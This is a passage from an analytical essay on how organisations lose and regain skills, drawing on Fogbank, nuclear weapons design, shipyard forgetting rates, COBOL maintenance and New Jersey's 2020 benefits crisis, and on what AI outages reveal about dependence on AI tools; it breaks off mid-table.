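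In March 2007 the final batches of Fogbank turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort failed to solve the problem in time, and the first refurbished warhead, due that September, was a year late.

*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in a Los Alamos laboratory journal, reports that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients and that the modern process failed because it removed the impurity. The workers of the 1980s hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even complete records and the help of the old staff might not have revealed the problem.

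GAO puts the cost overrun at $69 million. Only $22 million of that went on fixing Fogbank production. Another $23 million went on developing the substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby and maintaining its technicians' skills. Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* presents the full $69 million as the price of rediscovering the process. The overrun was about 2% of the programme's estimated cost of $3.1 billion. It excludes what the agency had always planned to spend on the new plant, so relearning cost more than the overrun suggests.

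The recovery time depends on the starting point. The agency completed the first refurbished warhead eight years after the programme began, but only 18 months after the faulty batches were discovered. Lost knowledge made the work necessary, but GAO blames poor management for the delay and notes that the plant and the warhead were both about a year late.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objects to a newspaper article that treated the delay as evidence of a general decline in America's nuclear infrastructure. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which favours eventual disarmament, argues that the agency only needed to give the work some emphasis. They have a point, but few organisations that lose a skill have national laboratories and a budget of billions.

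The same GAO report describes a second lost material, a plastic in the B61 bomb, that the NNSA never learned to make again. Tests showed that the old plastic didn't work properly under certain conditions. The agency tried to develop a substitute but failed, which added $11 million to the cost. The old plastic became acceptable after the military dropped a 1960s requirement covering conditions in which it no longer used the bomb. The agency could then get enough of the plastic from other B61s it was dismantling, so it didn't need to relearn how to make it. But officials took two years to tell the NNSA that the requirement was obsolete and another two to change it.

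### Could the world forget the bomb?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that even the ability to design nuclear weapons could fade in the same way. If design work stopped for perhaps two generations and nobody trained successors, states could still build the weapons, but they would have to reinvent much of the craft.

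Physicists on the original American atomic bomb project underestimated some of the engineering problems. One of them, Eugene Wigner, told a colleague that designing the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, many of them working on those problems.

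Copying the result was also slow. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full backing, yet they took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though some British scientists had worked on the American bomb, and ended up with a significantly different design.

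These comparisons can't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to produce the plutonium, a huge industrial task. Evidence from Iraq has a similar problem. Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and relevant software, but still had no bomb by 1991. Inspectors found a shortage of skilled people, but Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981 had also forced the Iraqis to take a harder route to bomb material.

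MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer programs could not replace their judgment. Many opposed a nuclear test ban and so had a motive to say this, but even the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge limits to their argument. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, which would encourage anyone trying to rebuild one. Engineers could bring relevant skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives, and a crude bomb might need much less skill than a modern one. They therefore decline to say how many months or years a reinvention would take. The evidence supports a delay of uncertain length rather than a permanent barrier, and the delay could be short if neighbouring industries preserved the necessary skills.

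The same limits apply to other lost skills. A country relearning one technology can borrow people from the rest of its economy, but if it had come to rely on AI in most fields, people in related professions might have lost their skills as well.

The three-year pause in American nuclear testing that began in 1958 is probably the closest parallel to dependence on AI. Some senior staff left, and designers relied more on computer simulations. One interviewee recalled that young people "really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, it showed that the simulations had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on the weapons. The designers had come to trust the simulations more just as they lost the means of checking them. Surveys of how much people trust their tools would therefore be a poor warning signal.

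The United States stopped underground nuclear testing again in 1992. Three years later, MacKenzie and Spinardi estimated that the country had no more than a few dozen fully experienced weapon designers, and that the number was falling. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes new ways of teaching weapon design and a research centre that preserves the knowledge. Such efforts can pass on a good deal, but students cannot test a new design in a real explosion.

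Some strategists hope that disarmed states could still deter each other by being able to rebuild their weapons. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes Christopher Ford's warning that relearning weapons design after a long absence can be "terribly hard". Any fallback that people have planned but don't practice has the same problem.

People who want nuclear disarmament to last want the skill of making the weapons to be lost, so their plans can show anyone trying to preserve a skill what to protect. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues for letting tacit knowledge erode and also dismantling the whole network of materials, competences, meanings and institutions around the weapons.

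### How fast organisations forget

Economists have tried to estimate a general rate of forgetting, most famously from American shipyards in the Second World War. The usual model, set out by David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, treats experience as a leaky stock:

E_t = λE_{t−1} + q_t

E is the organisation's stock of experience, q is its output in the current month, and λ is the share of experience it retains from one month to the next.

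In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated λ, the share of know-how retained from one month to the next, at about 0.75 for the shipyards. C. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), a study of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, implies about 0.96. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes Hidalgo, who gives the monthly loss as 15% to 25% for the 1990 shipyard study and 3% to 6% for Peter Thompson's later work.

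Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, is more sceptical about forgetting than Hidalgo's range suggests. He used records from the National Archives, adjusted for changes in the mix of ships each yard built, and concluded that the rate of forgetting "may well be zero".

The table shows what these rates would mean for a yard that built nothing for a year. The last column is based on a common rule of thumb that every doubling of experience cuts the labour needed per ship by a fifth.

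| Monthly loss | Experience left after a year | Time to lose half | Labour per ship on restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | 2.4 months | 3.0 times as much |
| 15% | 14% | 4.3 months | 1.9 times |
| 6% | 48% | 11 months | 1.3 times |
| 5% | 54% | 14 months | 1.2 times |
| 4% | 61% | 17 months | 1.2 times |
| 3% | 69% | 23 months | 1.1 times |
| 0% | 100% | never | the same |

Hidalgo's conclusion that an idle shipyard would lose half its knowledge in about a year holds only at the top of the 3% to 6% range. Even at the highest estimate, a 97% loss of experience, the last column shows that a yard would need three times as much labour per ship. That would be expensive, but the yard could still build ships.

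In this model, a yard that forgets quickly can recover sooner than one that forgets slowly. Suppose a yard in steady production stops for a year and then resumes at its old rate. If it forgets 25% a month, it regains 90% of its former experience in about eight months, because most of that experience was recent and a few months of new work replace it. If it forgets only 5% a month, it restarts with much more of its experience intact but takes about 30 months to reach the same 90%. The model assumes that the yard can return to full production on its first day back, which was impossible for Fogbank. People designing a warning system therefore can't infer recovery time from the rate of loss.

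The shipyard dispute also shows that productivity can be a misleading measure of know-how. If a yard switches to an unfamiliar type of ship, its productivity falls, and an analyst who misses the switch may mistake this for forgetting. The yards' productivity gains also overstated how much they had learned. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that the estimates of learning changed once he counted investment in equipment, and that the yards had raised productivity partly by letting quality fall.

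Data on whole firms also can't show whether a firm forgets because its workers get rusty or because they leave. David and Brachet could separate the two because they had records of individual paramedics on trauma-related ambulance runs in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. They found that staff turnover contributed twice as much to forgetting as the decay of individual skill.

To see what that ratio means, suppose that paramedics who stay keep 90% of their experience from one period to the next, while the firm keeps only 70% of the experience of those who leave. A third of the 30% lost when someone leaves would have been lost anyway, and the other two-thirds is lost because they left.

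The two causes call for different remedies, which can conflict. Strict schedules keep paramedics in practice by avoiding long gaps between shifts, but flexible schedules may persuade more of them to stay. Ambulance work has unusually high turnover, so the two-to-one ratio may not apply elsewhere. Still, it suggests that an organisation worried about its fallback should look at who is leaving before paying for refresher courses.

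### Tasmania and the size of the group

A skill can also fade when too few people practice it. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia around 10,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people there later stopped using bone tools and eating fish. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributed this to their small, isolated population.

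In his model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most people fall short, but a few do better through luck or insight. The larger the group, the better its best copy is likely to be. If α is the typical shortfall, β is the spread of results and N is the number of learners, average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill declines if the group's size, N, is below e^(α/β − 0.577). The group needs about 620 people to maintain the skill when α is seven times β and about 1,670 when α is eight times β, so a slightly harder skill can require a much larger group.

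Critics doubt that this happened in Tasmania. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that a simple toolkit may have been adequate for the way Tasmanians lived, and that they may have stopped fishing because other food yielded more for the same effort. Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed both the model's assumptions and the archaeological evidence for it in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016). One weak assumption is that learners can identify the best practitioner and get close enough to copy them. The values of α and β for the lost Tasmanian skills are also unknown, so the model can't give a minimum number of surgeons or programmers.

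Even if Henrich is right, his model has no point of no return while some practitioners remain. The change in skill depends only on the group's current size. With α at seven times β, a group of 300 loses about as much skill in each generation as a group of 1,200 gains, so ten generations of decline at the smaller size would take about eleven at the larger size to reverse. This suggests keeping small groups in contact, because the relevant size is the number of people who can learn from the best practitioner.

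### A warning list for crafts

Heritage Crafts, a British charity, has run a simple warning system for disappearing skills since 2017. Its Red List of Endangered Crafts places each craft in one of four categories:

- **Extinct:** nobody in the United Kingdom practises it any longer.
- **Critically endangered:** it is at serious risk of dying out, for example because few makers remain and they have no way to pass on the skill.
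- **Endangered:** enough makers remain to teach the next generation, but there are serious doubts about the craft's future.
- **Currently viable:** enough makers remain, and the craft is in reasonable health.

The assessors consider the number and ages of practitioners, the number of trainees, the opportunities for training and whether makers can earn a living. They combine these factors by judgment, which suits crafts with few makers and no official statistics but makes changes between editions harder to interpret.

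Between 2017 and 2023, the number of critically endangered crafts rose from 17 to 62, but the charity also went from assessing 169 crafts to assessing 259. The critically endangered share rose from 10% to 24%. Some of that increase may be real, and some may have come from adding crafts that people were already worried about. A list of professions losing their unaided skills would have the same problem unless its compilers fixed the set of professions at the start.

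A craft listed as extinct can be revived. The 2017 edition of the list classed the making of sieves and riddles (coarse sieves) as extinct. New makers then took it up, and the 2019 edition moved it to critically endangered. The craft had lapsed for less than a decade, and a sieve is a fairly simple object that a beginner can compare with an old one.

### Rebuilding Notre-Dame's roof

The April 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris destroyed a medieval oak roof frame that few modern carpenters would have known how to build. French carpenters rebuilt it, shaping much of the timber by hand with axes, and the cathedral reopened in December 2024.

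They could do this partly because small groups had been practising the old methods for reasons unrelated to the cathedral. Builders at Guédelon in Burgundy had been constructing a castle with thirteenth-century techniques since 1997, and some carpenters who had worked there joined the Notre-Dame project. Carpenters Without Borders, a volunteer group, had been using hand tools on historic buildings. In 2020, before the main work began, its members showed that the method was practical by making a full-size roof truss and raising it in front of the cathedral. French carpenters had also kept up the traditional art of drawing and marking out complex timber joints.

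The rebuilders had good documents as well, because two architects had surveyed the frame in detail a few years before the fire. Unlike the engineers working on Fogbank, they had both the plans and people who could carry them out. They also had plenty of oak and more than €800 million in donations for the whole restoration. Hardly anyone would have paid that much just to preserve medieval carpentry. Guédelon survives largely on ticket sales, which suggests that keeping a small group in practice can be cheap if people enjoy watching them work.

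### Three things to count

**A skill is safer when several independent groups still practise it.** If a group has a 5% chance of closing each year, it has about a 40% chance of closing within ten years. With three such groups, the chance of losing all of them in that time is about 6%, provided they close independently of one another. Three teams that depend on the same customer or the same software should count as closer to one. Fogbank had one government customer and one production plant, so nearly all practice stopped at once when production ended.

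**Time since anyone last did the whole task.** Practising only parts of a task can give false confidence. The NNSA's pilot plant made small amounts of Fogbank, but the agency discovered its most serious problem only in the final batches. An accounts department might likewise check sums by hand every week but not have closed a month's books unaided for years. Its managers should record the date of the last complete run and how many of the people who did it still work there. They should also keep samples of the finished work, because a new team needs something to compare its results with.

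**Trainees per retiring practitioner.** Suppose eight of a craft's 12 makers will retire within ten years, and half of its four trainees can usually be expected to finish and stay. The craft would then have two replacements for eight departures, a ratio of 0.25. The same calculation would work for the ageing programmers who maintain COBOL software. A ratio below one may be harmless if demand is also falling, so it should be considered alongside the number of people needed in an emergency. A low ratio is most urgent when the other two measures are also poor, because a retiring practitioner from the only remaining group may be the last person who has done the whole job.

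## COBOL maintainers as a test case

For at least twenty years, people have warned that the programmers who maintain COBOL, a language dating from 1959, would retire faster than anyone could replace them. Banks and governments still rely on it, so their experience is a rare chance to compare a long run of warnings with what happened. There was no general collapse, and employers found or trained enough people to read the language. But many employers lost track of what their own systems did, and the popular indicators hardly measured this loss.

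### Rules that exist only in the code

COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language) runs mostly on mainframes, the large central computers that process transactions in bulk. According to Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* (2018), programmers in the 1960s often worked in organisations where most people had never heard of a computer. They learned the rules that staff followed and wrote them into code. Those staff have since left, and the programmers rarely wrote handbooks, so the code is often the only complete record of the rules.

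Older COBOL code is hard to understand because any part of a program can change any variable, so a programmer who alters how a system rounds interest can't be sure what else will change. David Garza, whose firm extracts rules from old code, said in *Brain drain*, a 2012 IT World Canada article, that some organisations had forbidden anyone to touch their worst systems. One client had spent $1 million reconstructing its rules. Garza estimated that the job would have cost $200,000 and taken a tenth of the time if the old programmers had still been there. He had an interest in persuading clients to hire his firm early, but his is one of the few estimates of what it costs to lose the people who understand a system.

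Commonwealth Bank of Australia replaced its core system with software from the German company SAP. In 2008 it planned to spend A$580 million over four years, and it later added A$150 million to include two subsidiaries. The cost then rose to A$1.1 billion and the schedule slipped by a year, according to Finextra's *CBA extends core banking deadline by one year as costs skyrocket*. That was almost double the original budget and about 50% more than the enlarged one. In 2012 the chief executive announced that all retail and business customers had their deposit and transaction accounts on the new platform, as iTnews' *CommBank declares core bank overhaul complete* reported. The total cost, spread over five years, was about 15% of one year's profit.

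Thirteen years after Commonwealth Bank left COBOL, its replacement system had come to rely on legacy skills too. The system ran on mainframe infrastructure until October 2025, when the bank moved it to the cloud, according to iTnews' *How CBA unlocked 90 percent of its customer and transaction data*. The bank's *Align, focus and believe* (2026) says this second migration took 18 months, with five dress rehearsals instead of the planned three, and that the core was fully offline for only three hours. In iTnews' *CBA modernises its banking core*, an executive said the move had "reduced reliance on legacy skills".

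US federal agencies have made slower progress. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) reviewed 69 old systems and picked the 11 most in need of replacement. Eight used outdated languages, including the Treasury's two, which were 59 and 51 years old and ran on COBOL and assembly code. Only three of the 11 had complete modernisation plans. Agencies had finished modernising three of ten systems that GAO flagged in 2019 by February 2025. These are the worst cases, so they are weak evidence about a typical government system.

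### New Jersey in 2020

In the first week of March 2020, New Jersey received 7,910 new unemployment claims. Three weeks later it received 205,515. In early April the governor, Phil Murphy, appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, the programming language used in the state's benefits system.

New Jersey had been trying to replace its unemployment system since at least 2005. *New Jersey's Worker-centered Approach to Improving the Administration of Unemployment Insurance* (Evermore, 2023) describes a poorly documented mainframe, some of it older than the staff using it, in which changing one part could cause problems in another. A joint project with New York had failed. News 12's *Lawmakers ignored warnings that NJ's outdated unemployment system could cause problems* (2021) reports that political leaders had ignored years of warnings, and that Governor Murphy blamed the old technology but later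 opposed replacing it.

But something other than the mainframe may have failed first. Bill Hinshaw, who runs COBOL Cowboys, a firm of mostly older freelance programmers, was in contact with the state at the time. He told Communications of the ACM (*COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously*) that the mainframe had processed every claim that reached it, but the website in front of it could not cope. Hinshaw has reason to defend COBOL because he makes his living from it, but Evermore's interviews with state staff also point to faults outside the mainframe.

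| Problem in New Jersey | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Claims failed to get through | Website built for low volumes |
| 52% of users came by phone, to a site that didn't work on phones | Website design |
| Claimants had to confirm eligibility in a set 30-minute slot each week | Old back-end system, which the state could not adjust to allow longer slots |
| Changes to the rules risked unintended effects | Undocumented COBOL with decades of alterations |
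| Complicated claims waited for a decision | Too few staff, some of whom needed up to five screens to cross-check a claim |

The New Jersey Department of Labor (2021) says it faced the surge in unemployment claims with its pre-pandemic staffing and everyone working remotely. A year later it had tripled the staff supporting those claims to 1,500. More COBOL programmers would not have fixed the shortage of claims staff.

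*COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) compares the 28 states whose unemployment benefit systems used COBOL in 2020 with the other 22. From mid-March to December, credit and debit card spending fell by 2.8 percentage points more in the COBOL states. The share of claims paid more than 70 days late rose by 2.1 points more in those states. Navarrete estimates the lost national output at $40 billion or more.

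COBOL is only a proxy here. A state that still used it probably also had an old website and a cumbersome process, and their effects can't be separated from COBOL's in this study. The COBOL states also leaned Democratic and were more cautious about COVID, and that caution would have reduced spending anyway. Navarrete adjusts for this with the 2016 presidential vote, which may not capture all of the difference in caution.

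Before the pandemic, the COBOL states had a smaller share of very late claims than the others, so anyone judging risk by routine delays would have picked the wrong states. The weakness appeared only when claims surged and the rules changed at the same time.

Old state systems also shaped the federal relief bill. Many of its drafters wanted to replace a larger share of each worker's lost wages, but reprogramming the systems to do that would have taken too long. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week for everyone, and most recipients ended up with more than they had earned at work. This effect would not appear in an outage log because no system failed.

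### Where the famous numbers come from

Articles about COBOL often say that the world runs on 800 billion lines of it. Vanson Bourne's *Size of COBOL* (2022) explains that Micro Focus, a seller of COBOL tools, commissioned the estimate and saw a chance to "own" the subject. The research agency asked 1,104 people how much COBOL their organisations had. *How much COBOL is really out there* (Mortimer and Airey, 2024) shows that the agency then weighted the answers using Micro Focus's own estimates of the market. The Open Mainframe Project estimated 250 billion lines, according to Planet Mainframe's *COBOL, the incessant number cruncher*. These estimates are too far apart to show a trend, and even an exact count would not show whether anybody understood the code.

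Another common claim is that COBOL handles 95% of cash machine transactions. Increment attributes it to companies that keep COBOL systems working. The blog Cobsolete traces it to a 1997 survey of 421 mainframe users. Cobsolete is one person's polemic against COBOL, and some of its figures are guesses, but if it is right about the source, the 95% describes mainframe users in the 1990s. A 2017 Reuters report published by Firstpost, *Banks scramble to fix old systems as IT 'cowboys' ride into sunset*, gives no source for the estimate that $3 trillion of commerce flows through COBOL each day.

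In a 2012 survey by the trade magazine Computerworld, half of the respondents put the average age of their COBOL staff at 45 to 55, and another 22% put it above 55, according to results published in IT World Canada. More recently, BMC, which sells mainframe software, surveyed 1,000 mainframe technologists and found that just over half were millennials and that Generation Z's share had grown from 1% in 2018 to 15%, as CIO Dive reports. BMC benefits from a young mainframe workforce, while companies that sell migrations benefit from an ageing one. BMC's survey also covers everyone who works on mainframes, so it doesn't show how old the COBOL programmers are.

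Employer surveys go back further. IT World Canada's *Firms face Cobol crunch* reports one that Computerworld ran in 2006. The obvious modern comparison is the annual Arcati survey of mainframe users, described in Planet Mainframe's *Arcati 2026* (2026).

| | Computerworld 2006 | Computerworld 2012 | Arcati 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | IT managers at 352 firms | 357 people, of whom 131 answered on COBOL | 92 people, mostly recruited through mainframe groups |
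| Trouble with skills | 45% of COBOL users found its programmers harder to hire | 55% | About 39% felt some skills-gap pressure |
| Plans to leave | 36% of COBOL users were gradually migrating | 28% | 3.2% planned to decommission the mainframe within three years |

Only the two Computerworld surveys asked the same questions. Only about 218 and 131 people answered them, so the rise from 45% to 55% could be due to chance even if both samples had been random.

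The apparent improvement since then is even less reliable. With 92 respondents, the 39% has a margin of error of about ten points, and the 3.2% in Planet Mainframe's *Wrap-Up* (2026) is about three people. Hendley (2026), in *Mainframe Workforce Signals Are Shifting in 2026*, says the pressure was mostly where mainframes connect to other systems, so the question covered much more than COBOL. An organisation that gave up its mainframe because it couldn't find staff would also have dropped out of the survey.

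The Arcati survey shows how easily such data can mislead. In 2025 most respondents had more than 30 years' experience, but in 2026 the largest group was in mid-career. Planet Mainframe attributes the change to a different mix of respondents. An analyst tracking average experience would have inferred a wave of retirements that probably never happened.

### Why the shortage didn't become a collapse

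In the 2012 survey, 46% of respondents already saw a shortage of COBOL skills and another 22% expected one within five years. David Brown, who was responsible for 343 million lines of COBOL at Bank of New York Mellon, expected the greatest need for new staff within five to ten years. In 2018 Increment warned that "the crunch is coming". Both forecast periods have passed, and Planet Mainframe found no evidence of widespread staffing disruption in 2026.

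Employers had adapted. Some paid experienced programmers more than $100 an hour to come back, according to Firstpost. One bank laid off a programmer in 2012 and rehired him as a contractor two years later to fix problems that its managers had not foreseen. There is less evidence of a general pay rise, and most of it consists of stories about emergencies. Brown said that Java programmers could pick up COBOL fairly easily, though learning the bank's systems might take a year or more. IBM, which makes mainframes, said in 2017 that it had trained more than 180,000 developers in 12 years. The weak economy after 2008 also kept some older staff at work.

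Employers that couldn't pay enough had more trouble hiring COBOL programmers. Saginaw County in Michigan had not raised pay for eight years, and by 2012 one of its COBOL jobs had been vacant for two years. The county hired its own retirees on contract and outsourced the rest of the work. A national average would not show a shortage like this, which affects the public bodies that people most need in a crisis.

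The forecasters projected retirements but wrongly assumed that employers would not respond. They also focused on the language, which was easier to replace than the knowledge Brown worried about losing, an understanding of the bank's rules. In a 2025 survey by the IT services company Kyndryl, 70% of organisations struggled to find modernisation skills, but the scarcest were in AI and in connecting systems (Berryman, 2026, *Mainframe Careers Are Changing, Not Disappearing*).

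Forecasts of dependence on AI should allow for the same kinds of adaptation. However, retraining Java programmers in COBOL worked because they already knew how to program, and AI could leave fewer people with that skill.

### Counting who can change a system

Fortune (2023) reports that an Iowa welding supplier's only in-house COBOL expert died just before the company's software crashed in 2021. Counting the people able to change that software would have revealed the firm's risk years earlier, unlike tracking the average age of American programmers.

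An organisation could list its essential systems and report how many have two or fewer people able to change them. It should count only people who have made a working change to the system in the past two years, and list retirees on call separately. Suppose a bank has 200 systems and each capable person has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. With one person per system, the bank should expect 20 systems a year to be left with nobody who can change them. With two people per system, it should expect this to happen to two systems a year, and with three, to one system every five years. This assumes that people leave independently and that each system has its own people. If the same two programmers look after 50 systems, all 50 would be uncovered if both left.

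Headcounts can make an organisation look capable even when its staff are slow or afraid to change anything. The time taken to make a legally required change is harder to fake, because the law sets the task and the start date. It also allows a fair comparison when many organisations have to make the same change. In 2020 every US state had to start paying a new federal benefit to people, such as the self-employed, whom ordinary unemployment insurance didn't cover. New Jersey took a little over a month, which was about average, but it used a platform set up by its unemployment staff rather than its IT department. The record should therefore note whether a change was made inside the old system or outside it. It should also include the error rate, because otherwise agencies that rush will look good.

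Organisations also need to know whether they could rebuild a system after losing it. In a recovery exercise, staff restore the software on spare machines from the stored code and documents, without the usual expert in the room. The useful measures are the share of attempts that succeed, how long they take and how often somebody has to phone the expert. Commonwealth Bank needed two more rehearsals than it had planned, which suggests that one successful attempt is not enough. GAO's examples of what it scored in its federal audit include age, vendor support and operating costs, but none of these recovery measures.

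### When AI reads the code

*The mainframe moment* (Miller, 2026) attributes a sharp fall in IBM's shares in February 2026 to Anthropic's claims that its AI coding tools greatly reduce the time needed to understand and update old systems. The fall shows that investors thought AI might hurt IBM's business, which includes helping customers maintain such systems, but it isn't evidence that AI translates old code correctly. IBM responded that converting the code doesn't replicate the hardware and software tuned around it over decades, and that AI would strengthen the mainframe by preserving knowledge about it.

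Gartner (2026), a technology research and advisory firm, predicted in June that more than 70% of mainframe exits begun that year would fail to produce the intended benefits, because organisations overestimate AI. Even if that proves right, AI may not have made things worse, since exits from old systems were going badly long before AI. Evermore cites an estimate by 18F, a US government technology consultancy, that only 13% of major government IT overhauls succeed, though the two figures define success differently.

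The hopeful view is that AI can restore understanding that organisations have lost. It can read millions of lines of code and write the handbook that the original programmers never wrote. People could keep using that handbook if the AI later became unavailable. AI would also have made the Iowa firm less fragile, because the firm had only one expert but could have switched between several AI suppliers.

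Code doesn't always contain the reason for a rule. Suppose a benefits program holds certain payments for two days. An AI can find the line that causes the delay, but the code may not show whether the delay is a legal requirement or a 1983 workaround for a slow tape drive. The AI could search old statutes and memos for the answer, if anyone kept them.

When AI translates a COBOL system, a bank can run last year's transactions through the old and new versions and compare the results to the penny, even if nobody understands either version. Translation is therefore less likely than most AI work to replace dependence on a few scarce people with dependence on an AI whose work nobody can check. The comparison can still miss rare cases. If a rule affects one transaction in a million, a test on a million random transactions has a 37% chance of never triggering it. Rerunning old transactions also won't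 show how the new system handles a surge like New Jersey's, so the bank would have to simulate one.

Once the bank switches off the old system, it can no longer use that system's output as a source of answers. When the law next changes, no earlier program will show what the new payments should be, so someone has to work out some of the correct results independently. Unchecked AI is therefore more dangerous in the years after a migration than during it.

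An experiment could show which view is right for a particular system. Three groups of programmers would each get a copy of the system and the same change in the law to implement. One group would get the old documents, another a handbook written by AI but no AI, and the third the AI itself. If they took 30, 12 and 3 days respectively to produce a correct version, the handbook would have saved 18 days, and people would keep that benefit if the AI went away. If the times were 30, 29 and 3 days, nearly all the benefit would depend on continued access to AI.

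The organisation should repeat the experiment every couple of years with staff who have joined since the last one, using a change of similar difficulty. If the handbook group's time rises from 12 days to 25 while the AI group still takes 3, the system has become harder to maintain without AI, even though everyday work looks as fast as ever.

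## Outages, bans and drills as tests of the fallback

An AI outage affects all of the service's users at once, including people who would refuse to take a test of their unaided skill. It also shows how offices with identical usage figures differ in their dependence, since one may settle its insurance claims an hour late while another has to send its staff home.

Researchers have studied several outages, a national ban on ChatGPT and the sudden withdrawal of a leading coding model. Output sometimes dipped, but people could usually wait for the service to return or use another AI tool. These studies are therefore better evidence of dependence on particular tools than of how people would manage with no AI at all.

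### How to read an interruption

An observer must first estimate what people would have produced without the interruption. The same hour on an ordinary day is a reasonable guide, but overload causes some AI outages, so these may come at unusually busy times. Similar workers who kept access to AI are a better comparison. The observer then records how far output fell, whether errors rose, how long output took to recover and how much extra work people did afterwards to catch up.

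This catch-up time is how long people need to clear a backlog once AI is back, which is a different measure from how long their unaided skill takes to recover.

The meaning of a fall in output depends on what people did in the meantime:

| What people did | Output during the outage | Output afterwards | What the fall measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited | Falls sharply | Above normal until they catch up | How much work they postponed |
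| Switched to another AI | Dips briefly | Normal | Dependence on one supplier |
| Worked unaided | Falls to the unaided level | Normal once any backlog is gone | Dependence on AI |

A short questionnaire on the day would be enough to tell these apart. Without it, the totals can mislead. Take a translation agency that suffers one outage a year, during which everyone works unaided:

| Pages a day | Year one | Year two |
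|---|---|---|
| With AI | 100 | 150 |
| During the outage | 80 | 82 |
| Lost to the outage | 20 | 68 |
| Relative shortfall | 20% | 45% |

The shortfall has more than doubled, but as in the radiology example, the whole increase comes from better AI, not lost skill. It still matters because the agency may have promised customers 150 pages a day and can now deliver barely half of that in an outage.

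Now suppose that in year two 60% of the translators switched to a second AI supplier and worked at a rate of 145 pages, while the rest worked unaided at 82. Total output would be about 120 pages, a shortfall of 20%, the same as in year one. A manager who looked only at the total would conclude that nothing had changed. Even if the unaided rate had dropped from 82 to 60, the overall shortfall would be only 26%. To know how well its people work without AI, an organisation has to record unaided output separately.

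### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They reported that the Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

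That figure covers only releases of finished versions of a program. A programmer had about a 2.4% chance of making a release on a given day, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of their activity, such as how much code they submitted, did not change significantly.

Kreitmeir and Raschky then replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days on each side of the ban. They found no significant effect on overall output. Programmers closed about a third fewer issues (reported bugs and requests), but from a low base.

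Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to do some productive work on each of the first two business days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing novices down, though they can't rule out that it had distracted them instead. They measured experience by the age of a person's GitHub account, so a veteran who joined late would count as a novice.

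The ban was a weak test of the fallback because GitHub Copilot still worked and Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can bypass such blocks, jumped within days. *Beyond Code* (2025), which also used the ban, argues that a few days may be too short to see the effect because software development goes through cycles of design, coding and testing.

These results are dated. ChatGPT had been public for only four months at the time, so few people could have lost a skill through using it, and the mistakes that may have slowed novices came from a 2023 chatbot. Programmers in 2026 can have an AI agent write an entire code change, so they have more to lose in an outage than they did in 2023, but they also have more good alternatives.

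### Traders during ChatGPT outages

Studies of financial markets have found small but fairly consistent effects. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages. *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee) found a drop of roughly 6% on the New York Stock Exchange across eight major outages between February and August 2023. The drop was larger for companies that had just released news, as we would expect if investors were using ChatGPT to read the news.

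Retail investors seem to have reacted similarly. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) reports that their trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3% during outages. Their trades had also followed the sentiment that AI detected in company information, and WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that this link weakened during outages.

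A 6% fall in trading across a whole market doesn't measure how dependent any user was, because it could mean that 6% of trading stopped completely or that 60% of it shrank by a tenth. The figure means little unless we know how many people were using the tool. The fall also doesn't show that investors could not read a company's accounts without ChatGPT. Many may have decided to wait an hour, since a long-term investor loses almost nothing by doing so.

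### What stopped in 2025 and 2026

The best record of recent failures is in *AIDA*, where Wu (2026) used status pages and other reports to compile a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure providers between January 2025 and October 2026. The registry includes 709 disruptions of one to 24 hours each that affected programmers using services from 17 AI developers. At least one of those services was having such a disruption about 14% of the time.

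Wu compared these outages with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where anyone can see both when traders release new trading programs and when their existing programs trade. After an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new program changed as follows:

| Day | Releases compared with normal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
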